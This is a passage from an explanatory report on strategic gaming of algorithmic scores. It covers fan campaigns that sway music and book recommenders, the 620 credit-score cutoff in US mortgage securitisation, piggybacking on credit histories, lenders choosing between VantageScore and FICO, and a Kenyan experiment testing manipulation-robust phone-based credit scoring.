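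Users can also coordinate to change what other people see. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulates fans who promote a new song by adding it to their playlists. The researchers used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest the next songs in a playlist, and trained it on playlists by American Spotify users. Each fan added the song once and changed nothing else.

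The effect depended on where the fans put the song. In one strategy, they placed it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. The model has few examples of what follows a rare song, so a single one can determine its prediction. The researchers measured amplification, which is the share of other playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of playlists that fans altered.

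| Playlists altered | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Other playlists that get the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The last column is based on the rarest-song strategy, with which two hundred fans reach about one playlist in 220. That is a lot for an unknown artist but hardly noticeable across the service. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular songs that many fans had in their playlists. With 2% of playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, enough to reach a fifth of the other playlists.

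Fans would need to know which songs are rare, but they can use public play counts instead. Even using counts collected in 2024 for playlists from 2010 to 2017, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved more than 85% of the full effect.

The harm to others was small. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the promoted song's recommendations displaced a relevant song. The losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity, and no single competitor suffered disproportionately. However, the simulation ends at the list of recommendations, so it doesn't include listeners who might skip the song. It also leaves out rival fan groups.

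### Readers who boost niche books

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study when a campaign helps people whose tastes the platform has missed. They model ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, measured by singular value. If n people all give the same single item a rating of r, the singular value of that pattern is r√n.

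Suppose 100 listeners rate a hit at 5 and four others rate a folk song at 5. These two rating patterns have strengths of 50 and 10. A platform that discards patterns with strengths below 12 loses the folk pattern and recommends the hit to everyone. If 50 of the hit's fans also rate the folk song at 2, the strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 13.8 and the platform keeps it. The four folk fans then get the folk song, while the others still get the hit because they rate it higher.

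More participants do not always help. If all 100 fans of the hit give the folk song a 2, the weaker pattern falls to about 9.3. The platform then treats the folk song as something that fans of the hit mildly like, and again overlooks the four people who love it.

Fedorova and colleagues show that a successful campaign can also benefit the platform that users are protesting against. This is convincing if the platform values accurate recommendations. If it values engagement, the result is true almost by definition, because insincere ratings count as engagement too. In the example with 50 helpers, total ratings rise from 520 to 620, but only four listeners get a better recommendation.

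The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. They trained a language-model recommender on the records of 85,238 users and chose ten niche authors. In the campaign, 80% of the users interested in the most popular books added a book by one of these authors and interacted with earlier work by at least one of them. Before the campaign, the model recommended the niche books to between 7% and 58% of interested test users, depending on the author. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90% for every author, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

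Each author had only 10 to 26 such test users, and no real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed but did not test them. In their separate survey of 100 people, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The motive was fairly common among respondents, but the survey does not show that they took part in organised campaigns.

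### Legitimate influence or manipulation

One argument for such campaigns is that recommendations are already biased. In the Deezer model, 10% of artists received 80% of recommendations before any fans intervened. Making small changes to their playlists is one of the few ways fans can influence the service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that such action can counter a platform's power without seriously harming its other users.

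However, listeners outside the campaign take a recommendation as a prediction about their own taste, when it partly reflects a plan they don't know about. A fan who puts a song after the rarest track in a playlist doesn't necessarily think the two belong together, so the placement is gaming in the sense used earlier. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could also use the method, as could one person who controls many playlists. Stars have more fans to mobilise than newcomers, so widespread use could increase the inequality the method was meant to reduce.

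Maya's swipe is easier to defend because it mainly affects her own feed and shows what she wants to see next more accurately than a view would. Campaigns by real fans are less clear-cut, but they differ from paid or automated plays because the fans want the artist to succeed and accept the change to their own playlists. The model can't distinguish these cases, since 200 altered playlists look the same whether they belong to 200 fans or to one record label. A platform that wants to allow fan campaigns but ban paid or automated plays has to check who controls the accounts.

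### What explicit controls could change

Users like Maya have to strategize because the app uses the videos they watch for enjoyment to choose what to recommend next. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises that views of broadly liked content will not affect recommendations. Minority users in their example could then watch mainstream videos freely, but the platform would have less information about them and might recommend worse videos later.

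About 30% of survey respondents said they would use TikTok differently in a private mode. Some would watch videos they feared would otherwise clog their feeds, and others would explore more. Another 14% said they would change nothing because they expected less personalized recommendations in that mode. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not test such a mode on a real service.

Platforms could also do more of the work of discovering users' tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* suggests using carefully designed temporary interventions, like the boosted bedtime clips, to find interests the recommender has missed.

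Haupt and colleagues expect explicit feedback, such as likes and follows, to be easier to interpret, because users can give it without giving up anything they want to watch. That may not hold, because people's use of likes and dislikes in the music-player experiment changed considerably with what they believed about the algorithm. A like can mean "I enjoyed this" or "show me more", and the two can conflict. A button that asks only about future recommendations would be less ambiguous. Maya could watch the baking video and then ask for fewer like it, if she trusted the app to follow her request and ignore the view. Such a button would do little about coordinated campaigns, which aim to change other people's feeds.

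## Credit scores in the US mortgage market

American mortgage lenders and borrowers have both had reasons to use credit scores to make loans look safer than they are, because the people who later buy the loans rely on those scores. Misleading data in mortgage lending causes financial losses, often for someone other than the person or company that made it misleading, whereas a viewer who misleads a video app gets a few poor recommendations.

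### What the score contains and who relied on it

A FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment, or worse, in the next two years. It runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. The company calculates it from a person's file at a credit bureau and does not consider income, savings or employment. By its published weights, payment history counts for about 35%, the amounts owed for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each.

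A lender that keeps a mortgage on its own books has reason to learn more about the applicant than the credit score shows. Its loan officer can ask how secure the applicant's job is, or whether a large expense is coming. Economists call such knowledge soft information because it is hard to put in a contract or pass on to others. The score is hard information, which people outside the lender can read as easily as the loan officer can.

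The difference began to matter when lenders stopped keeping their loans. In securitisation, a lender sells its mortgages to a company that pools them and sells investors the right to the payments. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that set the standards for most ordinary mortgages. From the late 1990s, investment banks also built pools of subprime mortgages, which are more expensive loans to riskier borrowers. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined whether this trade weakened lenders' incentive to check their borrowers. It reports that the share of subprime lending sold into such pools rose from less than 30% in 1995 to more than 80% in 2006. Investors in the pools saw the score and the terms of each loan, but nothing that a loan officer had learned from talking to the borrower.

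### The jump at 620

In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac warned lenders to be careful with borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues used that threshold for a regression discontinuity design, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing cases just above and just below its cutoff. In the general population, the number of people at each score changes smoothly, and a person with 621 is barely a better risk than one with 619. If loans to people just above and just below 620 turn out very differently, the likely cause is something lenders or investors do at that score. The researchers fitted one smooth curve to the loans below 620 and another to those above it, then measured the gap between the curves at 620.

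Their data covered more than a million securitised subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. The number of low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income, rose by about 110% at the line. Those just above the line defaulted 10 to 25% more often than those just below it, or roughly half to one percentage point more on an average rate of about 5%, although their higher credit scores should have made them default slightly less often. Interest rates and the size of loans relative to house prices were much the same on both sides.

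Keys and colleagues attribute the gap to whether lenders expected to sell the loan. Investors readily bought loans above 620, so a lender gained little by investigating the borrower. A loan at 619 was more likely to stay on the lender's books, and the lender would then bear the loss from a default. Loans with full documentation fit this explanation. Their number doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but defaults did not change significantly there, perhaps because proof of income left less for a loan officer to discover.

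Borrowers could have produced the same pattern by inflating their own scores to get over the line. The researchers checked for this in a separate loan dataset that tracked borrowers' scores after the purchase. A temporarily inflated score should fall soon afterwards, but borrowers just above 620 were no more likely to see a fall than those just below. At this cutoff, at least, lenders rather than borrowers seem to have caused the pattern.

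### What the line was for

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above a credit score of 620 but dispute the reason. They trace the cutoff to instructions for screening applicants. In 1995, Freddie Mac told lenders to give a basic review to applicants above 660, a comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and an especially detailed one to those below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance and said it had no minimum score. Both companies then built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used, even for loans the lenders kept or sold elsewhere. The software was more likely to refer an application to a person, rather than approve it outright, at a score of 619 than at 620.

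A simple model shows why a lender might want such a line even if it never sold a loan. Suppose that a detailed review costs c, as a share of the loan, and detects a fraction s of the applicants who would default. If a default loses the whole loan and an applicant's chance of default is d, the review pays for itself when

d × s > c.

If a review costs 1% of the loan and catches half of future defaulters, the lender should review only applicants whose default risk is above 2%. Just above that risk level, the review removes half of the defaulters, so about 1% of loans default, compared with 2% just below it, where loans are made without a review. The default rate therefore doubles as the credit score improves past the cutoff, even though the lender bears every loss itself. The model does not explain why the number of loans also doubled, because the review would have to turn away or discourage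 about half of the applicants to have that effect.

Separating the two accounts requires knowing whether the share of loans that lenders sold also jumps at 620. Keys and colleagues could not show this with their main data, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, which only private investors bought, the default rate jumped by 3.4 points and the share sold rose by 2 points, from about 81%. The screening rule could itself have caused that small rise, because buyers are wary of loans where the lender has investigated the borrower and knows things they don't.

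The 620 cutoff also persisted after the market that was supposed to have created it shrank. Private pools took in $1,146 billion of mortgages in 2006 and $58 billion in 2008, but the number of loans still jumped at 620 in 2008 and 2009, and defaults still rose there. Both patterns appeared, too, among loans that government agencies insured, nearly all of which lenders sold regardless of the borrower's score.

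In their most effective test, Bubb and Kaufman applied the earlier study's method to the opposite hypothesis, that keeping loans makes lenders careless. They looked only at loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans also jumped at a score of 620, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, which would prove the opposite hypothesis by the earlier study's reasoning. The result instead shows that lenders relaxed their checks above 620 on all loans, so a jump among sold loans cannot be attributed to the sale.

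Both sides also claim support from Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 and soon weakened them. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of securitised loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force and quickly returned afterwards. Their theory predicts extra defaults above 620 in normal times and no gap under the laws. But in these two states they found no extra defaults above 620 in normal times, and fewer defaults above it than below it under the laws. Bubb and Kaufman add that the laws restricted risky lending directly, and that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

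In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) reply that the effect is specific to low-documentation subprime loans, and that analyzing these loans together with ordinary mortgages hides it. They also argue that it works through how fast a loan sells as well as whether it sells. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the two markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the smaller loans had been held by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and by private pools at another. They also object to studying low-documentation loans alone, because asking for fewer documents is one way a lender relaxes its checks. At a score of 620, the time to sale barely changed for the smaller loans. For the larger ones it fell by about three weeks, a period in which well under 1% of loans near that score defaulted.

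Bubb and Kaufman's argument is more convincing. Comparing loans at credit scores of 619 and 621 cannot measure how securitisation affected lenders' care, because lenders would have changed their checks at 620 anyway. Securitisation may still have made them careless across the whole range of scores, but this comparison could not detect that.

### A model that learned from careful lenders

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied that wider problem by comparing periods instead of neighbouring scores. They examined securitised subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, while the share of loans that lenders sold was rising. A statistical model fitted to loans from the early years predicted too few defaults in the later years. Its errors were largest for borrowers about whom soft information would have been most valuable.

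This invented example shows how such a model can fail even when its data are correct. A thousand people with a score of 620 apply for identical loans. Nine hundred have secure jobs, and 4% of them will default. The other hundred are about to lose their jobs, and 30% of them will default. A careful lender calls employers and refuses those hundred, so 36 of its 900 loans default. A model fitted to its records will estimate a default risk of 4% for a score of 620.

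Suppose the calls cost $300 per applicant, or $300,000 in total. If the lender refuses the hundred, it also gives up a profit of $5,000 on each of the 70 who would have repaid, or another $350,000. But it avoids 30 defaults, and if each would cost $40,000, it saves $1.2 million. The calls are well worth making as long as the lender keeps the loans.

If investors pay for the score and the loan terms alone, the lender gets the same price for a loan whether or not it makes the calls. The calls cost it $300,000 plus the fees on a hundred loans, and all the savings go to somebody else, so it stops calling and lends to everyone. Now 66 of 1,000 loans default, or 6.6%, while the model still predicts 4%. Every score is correct and every borrower has told the truth, but a score of 620 had meant a 4% default rate only because a loan officer was also checking things that nobody recorded.

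The error can then grow. People who expect a careful lender to refuse them may not apply, but they have reason to apply once they hear that nobody is calling employers. If the share of borrowers with insecure jobs rises to a fifth, the default rate at the same score reaches 9.2%. Refitting the model would eventually correct the estimate, but the lender will have made many more such loans before the defaults appear.

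Uday Rajan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that once lenders' incentives change, the same recorded facts no longer predict the same outcomes. Checking only the inputs for drift, such as changes in the average score of new borrowers, would have missed this. It might even have been reassuring, because the average score on low-documentation subprime loans rose from 630 in 2001 to 655 in 2006.

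The obvious alternative explanation is house prices, which stopped rising in 2006 and then fell, so any model fitted in better years would have predicted too few defaults. An and colleagues found in 2012 that a model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults among loans from 2006 by roughly 40%, but that figure alone does not show how much of the error was due to lenders and how much to prices. Even the concentration of errors among certain borrowers does not separate the two causes, because falling prices also hurt people with small deposits and little savings more than others. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitisation.

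Interest rates provide better evidence, because lenders set them before anyone knew what house prices would do. Rajan and colleagues found that as securitisation increased, lenders came to base their rates only on the facts they reported to investors. In the invented example, a lender that once charged an insecure borrower more now charges everyone with a score of 620 the same. Interest rates also became worse predictors of default, as expected if they no longer reflected what loan officers knew. Lenders therefore seem to have stopped using soft information, but this doesn't establish what share of the later defaults resulted from the change.

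### Rented credit histories

Borrowers also have reasons to care about cutoffs such as 620. Bubb and Kaufman found far more government-insured loans from 2008 and 2009 at scores of exactly 620 and 660 than at the scores on either side. They suggest that some people waited to apply until their score reached the cutoff. Waiting can be harmless, and a person who pays bills on time while waiting may well become a better risk.

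Other borrowers pay to have someone else's credit history added to their file. A credit card holder can usually add another person to the account as an authorised user, and many card companies then report the account's whole record in that person's file too. Parents do this for their children, and some credit-repair businesses sell it to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer pays a fee, and a cardholder with a long record of on-time payments adds the customer's name to the account, often without handing over a card.

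*Credit Where None Is Due?* (2010), by Avery, Brevoort and Canner, three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated that piggybacking raises scores most for people with few accounts or short credit histories. If someone's only account is a year old, adding a 15-year-old account raises the average age from one year to eight. If someone already has ten accounts with an average age of eight years, buying the same addition raises the average only to about 8.6. Lenders know least about people with little credit history, so a false signal about them is also the most misleading.

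Paying down a card differs from renting a place on a stranger's account because it reduces the borrower's debt. Suppose two people with scores of 605 want to reach 620. One uses $3,000 of savings to reduce the balance on a nearly full card. Her score rises because she owes less, and her lower monthly payments leave her more money for a mortgage. The other pays $800 to rent a place on a stranger's account. His score may rise as much, but his debts are the same and he has $800 less. Only he has gamed the score in the sense used in this report. A borrower who pays off a card for the month of the application and then fills it up again is somewhere in between, and a score based only on the latest balance would treat her the same as someone who has really reduced her debt.

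Fair Isaac struggled to close the loophole. In 2007 it announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would also have erased the histories of many married people whose accounts are in a spouse's name, and federal rules on equal access to credit require lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company said instead that the formula would count authorised-user accounts but limit the benefit of rented ones. It has not explained exactly how. Secrecy is a reasonable defence, since sellers could use a published test to choose which accounts to offer, but it also means that a daughter on her mother's card can't find out whether the formula has wrongly classed the account as rented.

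Mortgage lenders, however, kept using the older versions of the score that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required. The change therefore had little effect on mortgages, where a few points can be worth thousands of dollars over the life of a loan.

### Two scores for one mortgage

VantageScore 4.0 became a competitor to the classic FICO versions in 2026. It is a joint product of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. It uses trended data, a record of how a person's balances and payments have changed from month to month, so paying down a balance for a single month should do less to raise the score. It can also score people whose credit histories are too short for the classic FICO model.

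The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved VantageScore 4.0 in July 2025. In April 2026 it announced a trial with selected lenders, while all others had to keep using classic FICO. On September 3, its director, Bill Pulte, opened the new score to all approved lenders. According to The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender*, about 50 lenders had taken part in the trial, and more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies securitised from May to August used VantageScore. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system in September included a VantageScore. An application can include a score without the lender relying on it, so this larger figure is a better measure of how many lenders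 are considering VantageScore than of how many have switched to it. Once (2026), in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, cites a 44-year lending veteran who expects the new score to take a long time to become standard.

When two scores are available, a lender may be able to check both and use the higher one. The Mortgage Reports gives the hypothetical example of a borrower with a FICO score of 612 and a VantageScore of 628 who applies to a lender with a minimum score of 620. The lender would reject the application or refer it for review if it used only FICO, but could proceed if it used VantageScore. The higher score might also get the borrower a lower price on the loan.

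For this borrower that may be fair, since the new score could have noticed two years of falling balances that the old one missed. Across many borrowers, though, choosing the higher score introduces a bias even if both scores are equally good. Suppose that each equals a borrower's true creditworthiness plus a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and that the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The higher of the two then exceeds the truth on average by

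σ × √((1 − ρ)/π).

If σ is 20 points and the errors are unrelated, the average borrower gains 11 points without having changed. If the correlation is 0.75, which may be more realistic for two scores built from the same bureau files, the gain is about 6 points. The effect is concentrated at the cutoffs. With unrelated errors, a borrower whose true score is 610 has a 31% chance of reaching 620 on one score and a 52% chance of reaching it on at least one of two. Lenders already receive scores from three bureaus, but they usually use the middle one, which doesn't have this upward bias.

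If most lenders chose the higher of a borrower's two scores, a given score would indicate a riskier borrower than before, as happened with 620 when the telephone calls stopped. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could respond by raising their charges at every score. Borrowers whose two scores agree would then pay more, as would customers of lenders that did not shop around for the higher score.

The companies and agencies involved have mostly argued about accuracy and competition rather than the effect of letting lenders choose between scores. VantageScore says its score is more predictive, citing what it calls several independent studies, and that competition could save consumers and lenders up to $1 billion in the first year. A more accurate score would have smaller errors and so leave less to exploit, but the higher of two good scores is still biased upwards. In their announcement, quoted in ABA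 Banking Journal's *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (2026), the agencies hope to "help foster competition and innovation" and to score more people accurately. Those are real benefits, particularly for people with thin credit files, but they require only a second score, and lenders don't need to be able to choose between the two after seeing both.

FICO's newer model, FICO 10T, also uses trended data. In 2022, FHFA planned to require both 10T and VantageScore 4.0 on every loan, which would have left lenders no choice of score. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had still not adopted 10T by late September 2026, and that they had unified their pricing for loans with VantageScore 4.0 and classic FICO. If a 680 now gets the same price on either scale, any difference in the risk it represents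 matters a good deal. Where one score runs higher for the same borrower, a common price rewards whoever picks that score. Pulte has said that he is also considering credit reports from two bureaus instead of three, which would add another choice if lenders could decide which two.

Historical data can show how far FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 scores differ on the same loans, and which better predicts default. In April, Fannie Mae planned to publish FICO 10T scores for loans it had acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, and further VantageScore 4.0 data for April 2023 to September 2025. These data leave out refused applicants and come from years when lenders could not gain by picking the higher score. A price table fitted to them would therefore have the same flaw as the model trained on careful lenders' loans. To see whether lenders are now picking the higher score, Fannie Mae and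 Freddie Mac would have to record both scores on new loans and check whether borrowers default more often when the score the lender did not use was much lower.

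## A phone-based credit score tested against gaming in Kenya

App lenders in Kenya score borrowers on data that are much easier to change than an American mortgage applicant's credit file. The lender's app runs in the background on the borrower's phone and collects records of calls, texts, movements and the use of other apps. A model turns these records into a score, which the lender uses to decide whether to offer a small loan, typically about $5. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018.

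A borrower who learns that the score rewards phone calls can make more of them. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's approval rules, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. An earlier draft of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), adds that several lenders restricted their lending after people gamed their scores. Ordinary customers think about the score too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of a larger digital loan was among the five main reasons people gave for saving in a mobile money account.

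### A published rule and a predictable response

The theory of strategic classification takes its name from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. A designer announces a decision rule, and people then change their features if the better decision is worth more to them than the change costs. The designer anticipates this and looks for the rule that will work best after people respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but they gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost. Their model assumes that the designer knows the costs and that everyone faces the same ones. Björkegren and colleagues instead measured the costs and tested the resulting rules on people, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

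The simplest version of their model has a single behaviour, x, such as the number of texts a person sends in a week. The score is α + βx, where β is the weight on the behaviour and α is a constant. Each person has a natural level of the behaviour, x₀, and the manipulation cost of moving away from it is ½C(x − x₀)². A larger C means that the behaviour is harder to change. The person chooses x to maximise

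α + βx − ½C(x − x₀)².

One more unit of x adds β to the score and about C(x − x₀) to the cost. The person stops where the two are equal, which gives

x = x₀ + β/C.

With a weight of 2, people change a behaviour by 4 units if it is easy to change (C = 0.5) and by only 0.2 if it is hard to change (C = 10). The score rises by 8 points in the first case and by 0.4 in the second, and in both cases the effort offsets half of the gain. When a score uses several behaviours, C becomes a matrix that also shows whether changing one behaviour makes another easier to change.

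If everyone found gaming equally easy, it would waste effort without making the score less accurate, because all scores would rise by 8 points and the lender could subtract 8 from each. The score becomes less accurate because some people are better at gaming than others. Suppose half of the applicants shift the easily changed behaviour by 2 units and gain 4 points, while the other half shift it by 6 units and gain 12. After the lender subtracts the average gain of 8 points, the first half have scores 4 points too low and the second half have scores 4 points too high.

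### Why regression keeps the cheap behaviour

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit past data. LASSO, a common variant, adds a penalty for large weights, so weak predictors drop out of the formula. Neither method accounts for how easily people can change a behaviour.

In an invented example, a lender wants to predict a quantity that is twice the natural level of the easy-to-change behaviour. That level varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. The hard-to-change behaviour follows the easy-to-change one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difficulty of changing each behaviour and people's ability to game are as above, and the lender always subtracts the average gain from gaming. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of how far off the predictions typically are.

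| Rule | Weight on cheap behaviour | Weight on costly behaviour | Error without gaming | Error with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| LASSO with the best possible penalty | 0.84 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 0.51 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The regression rule predicts past data perfectly, but once people respond to it, its error is twice the 2.00 that would result from giving every applicant the average score. LASSO reduces the damage by shrinking the weight on the behaviour that is easy to change. But it never moves any weight to the behaviour that is harder to change, because that behaviour adds nothing to the prediction in data from before the gaming began.

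The strategy-robust rule uses the weights that minimise error after people change their behaviour as predicted. It does worse than regression on honest data but much better on gamed data. It keeps some weight on the behaviour that is easy to change, because that behaviour still contains information. A lender who excluded it and used only the behaviour that is harder to change would have an error of about 0.90. Björkegren and colleagues found a similar drawback in simulations based on their Kenyan data. Excluding the behaviours that were easiest to change also removed useful predictors, and in extreme cases it left LASSO with no predictors at all.

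### Measuring what it costs to change a behaviour

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to how they used their phones. They worked with the Busara Center, a research centre in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 Kenyan adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as when they called or texted, which apps they used and how full the battery was.

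In some weeks, participants received a flat payment and had no reason to change anything, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered to pay them for one particular behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money instead. Because the offers were random, the difference in behaviour between rewarded and ordinary weeks shows how strongly people respond to a reward.

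The estimated costs are in cents per squared action. In the formula above, the predicted weekly response to a reward of one cent per action is one cent divided by the cost.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Predicted change for one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
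| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of an evening call, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

People changed their texting more easily than their calling, because calls cost more, and changed outgoing texts and calls more easily than incoming ones. Complicated patterns, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Rewarding one behaviour could also change others. Participants who were paid for missed incoming calls, for example, sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

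Most of the individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people respond to rewards in general is much stronger than the evidence about any one behaviour. The highest cost estimates show only that the researchers saw almost no response, and their method assumes a high cost where the data are weak.

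Gaming ability varied widely. A person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change behaviour as a person at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. But when the researchers re-estimated the model with only one rewarded week per person, as a lender might see, the average difference reversed and the estimates varied greatly from draw to draw. The estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change hardly moved. The online appendix to the final version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, reports these checks and is on the American Economic Association's website.

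### Paying people to look rich

From November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers tested complete scoring rules. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner or someone with an above-average intelligence test score. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen. Some participants faced a LASSO rule and others a strategy-robust one. Some learned only which trait the rule was meant to predict, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

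The LASSO rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call made and nothing for texts received. It deducted 0.11 cents for each text sent and 0.12 cents for each evening text, a behaviour that was somewhat harder to change. By the formula β/C, a typical participant should send 11 fewer texts under the LASSO rule, and about 3 fewer texts plus 2 fewer evening texts under the robust rule.

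The researchers measured the difference between what each rule paid a person and what it should have paid, given the person's actual income, test result or other characteristic. Across all the rules, the errors were:

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the LASSO rule's error by 23%. Switching from the secret LASSO rule to the disclosed robust rule raised error by only 9.3%, which Björkegren and colleagues describe as a 59% cut in the error added by transparency, with a standard error of almost 19 percentage points. The robust rule's error was 11% higher when disclosed than when secret. The 2025 version and the 2026 appendix report the same errors, which replace the 2023 draft's estimates of 17% and 6%.

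Once both formulas were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the other rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The difference was not significant for the income rule alone, where there were only 164 weekly observations.

A check in the appendix makes the effect of disclosure less certain. It excludes participants who had practice because they had earlier been rewarded for the same behaviours that a test rule used. Among the rest, the robust rule still beat LASSO by 12% when both formulas were public. But the LASSO rule's error was $5.12 when its formula was secret and $4.68 when it was disclosed, so disclosure seemed to help. The secret figure is very noisy, with a standard error of $0.45, so this is probably not evidence that publishing a formula improves it. The check does show that the robust rule's advantage is better established than the 23% estimate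 for the effect of disclosure.

The model was also more useful for choosing a rule than for predicting its error. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rule, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding formulas that are easy to game and may not need precise cost estimates. Their survey of 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, supports this. Respondents guessed how Kenyans would respond to various rewards, and their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in a simulation, an income rule based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. For the intelligence rule, using the guesses made almost no difference.

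### How far the result applies to lending

The payments were about as large as a typical app loan, but participants could gain little by gaming. Under the LASSO rule for income, a hundred extra calls would have earned them 63 cents. A borrower just below a lender's threshold can get an entire loan by changing a few behaviours, and someone with 30 SIM cards can get 30 loans. Participants also kept their payments, whereas borrowers have to repay their loans or face the consequences. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would game a real credit score, or whether those who did would default more often.

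Phone use was also a weak predictor of the characteristics the app estimated. It explained only about 3% of the differences in income and intelligence between participants, possibly because they were fairly similar and the researchers observed them only briefly. The robust rule mostly avoided adding errors to a poor prediction. A lender with years of repayment records might have a much more accurate prediction, and so more to lose from gaming.

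Two further choices could have made the robust rule look better than it would in general. The researchers selected characteristics for which the LASSO and robust rules differed noticeably, and acknowledge that rules for these characteristics may be unusually easy to game. They also used short linear formulas. Lenders' models may contain hundreds of behaviours whose effects depend on one another. Such models are harder to understand and game, but people's responses to them are also harder to predict.

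Each test rule lasted a week, so people had little time to exchange tips or build tools. The measurements of how hard each behaviour is to change date from 2019 and 2020, and the difficulty could fall quickly if someone sold an app that made calls or sent texts automatically. In the invented example, if such an app made the harder behaviour as easy to change as the other one, the robust rule's error would rise from 0.74 to 1.74, almost as bad as having no score. A lender would have to measure the difficulty again whenever tools or call prices changed.

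It could do so on live applications by making small random changes to the published weights, and the appendix shows how to estimate costs when a rule is already in use and people are gaming it. But these random changes could lead to different decisions for two applicants with identical phone records, which a lender might find hard to justify.

### Secrecy and constant retraining

Most operators keep their formulas secret and retrain them when they stop working. In Kenya, secrecy was effective over one-week periods. Participants who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in about 75% of comparisons. Those who saw only the app's target did so in 39%, less often than random changes would produce. For instance, people who tried to look rich without knowing the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts, though these changes were not statistically significant.

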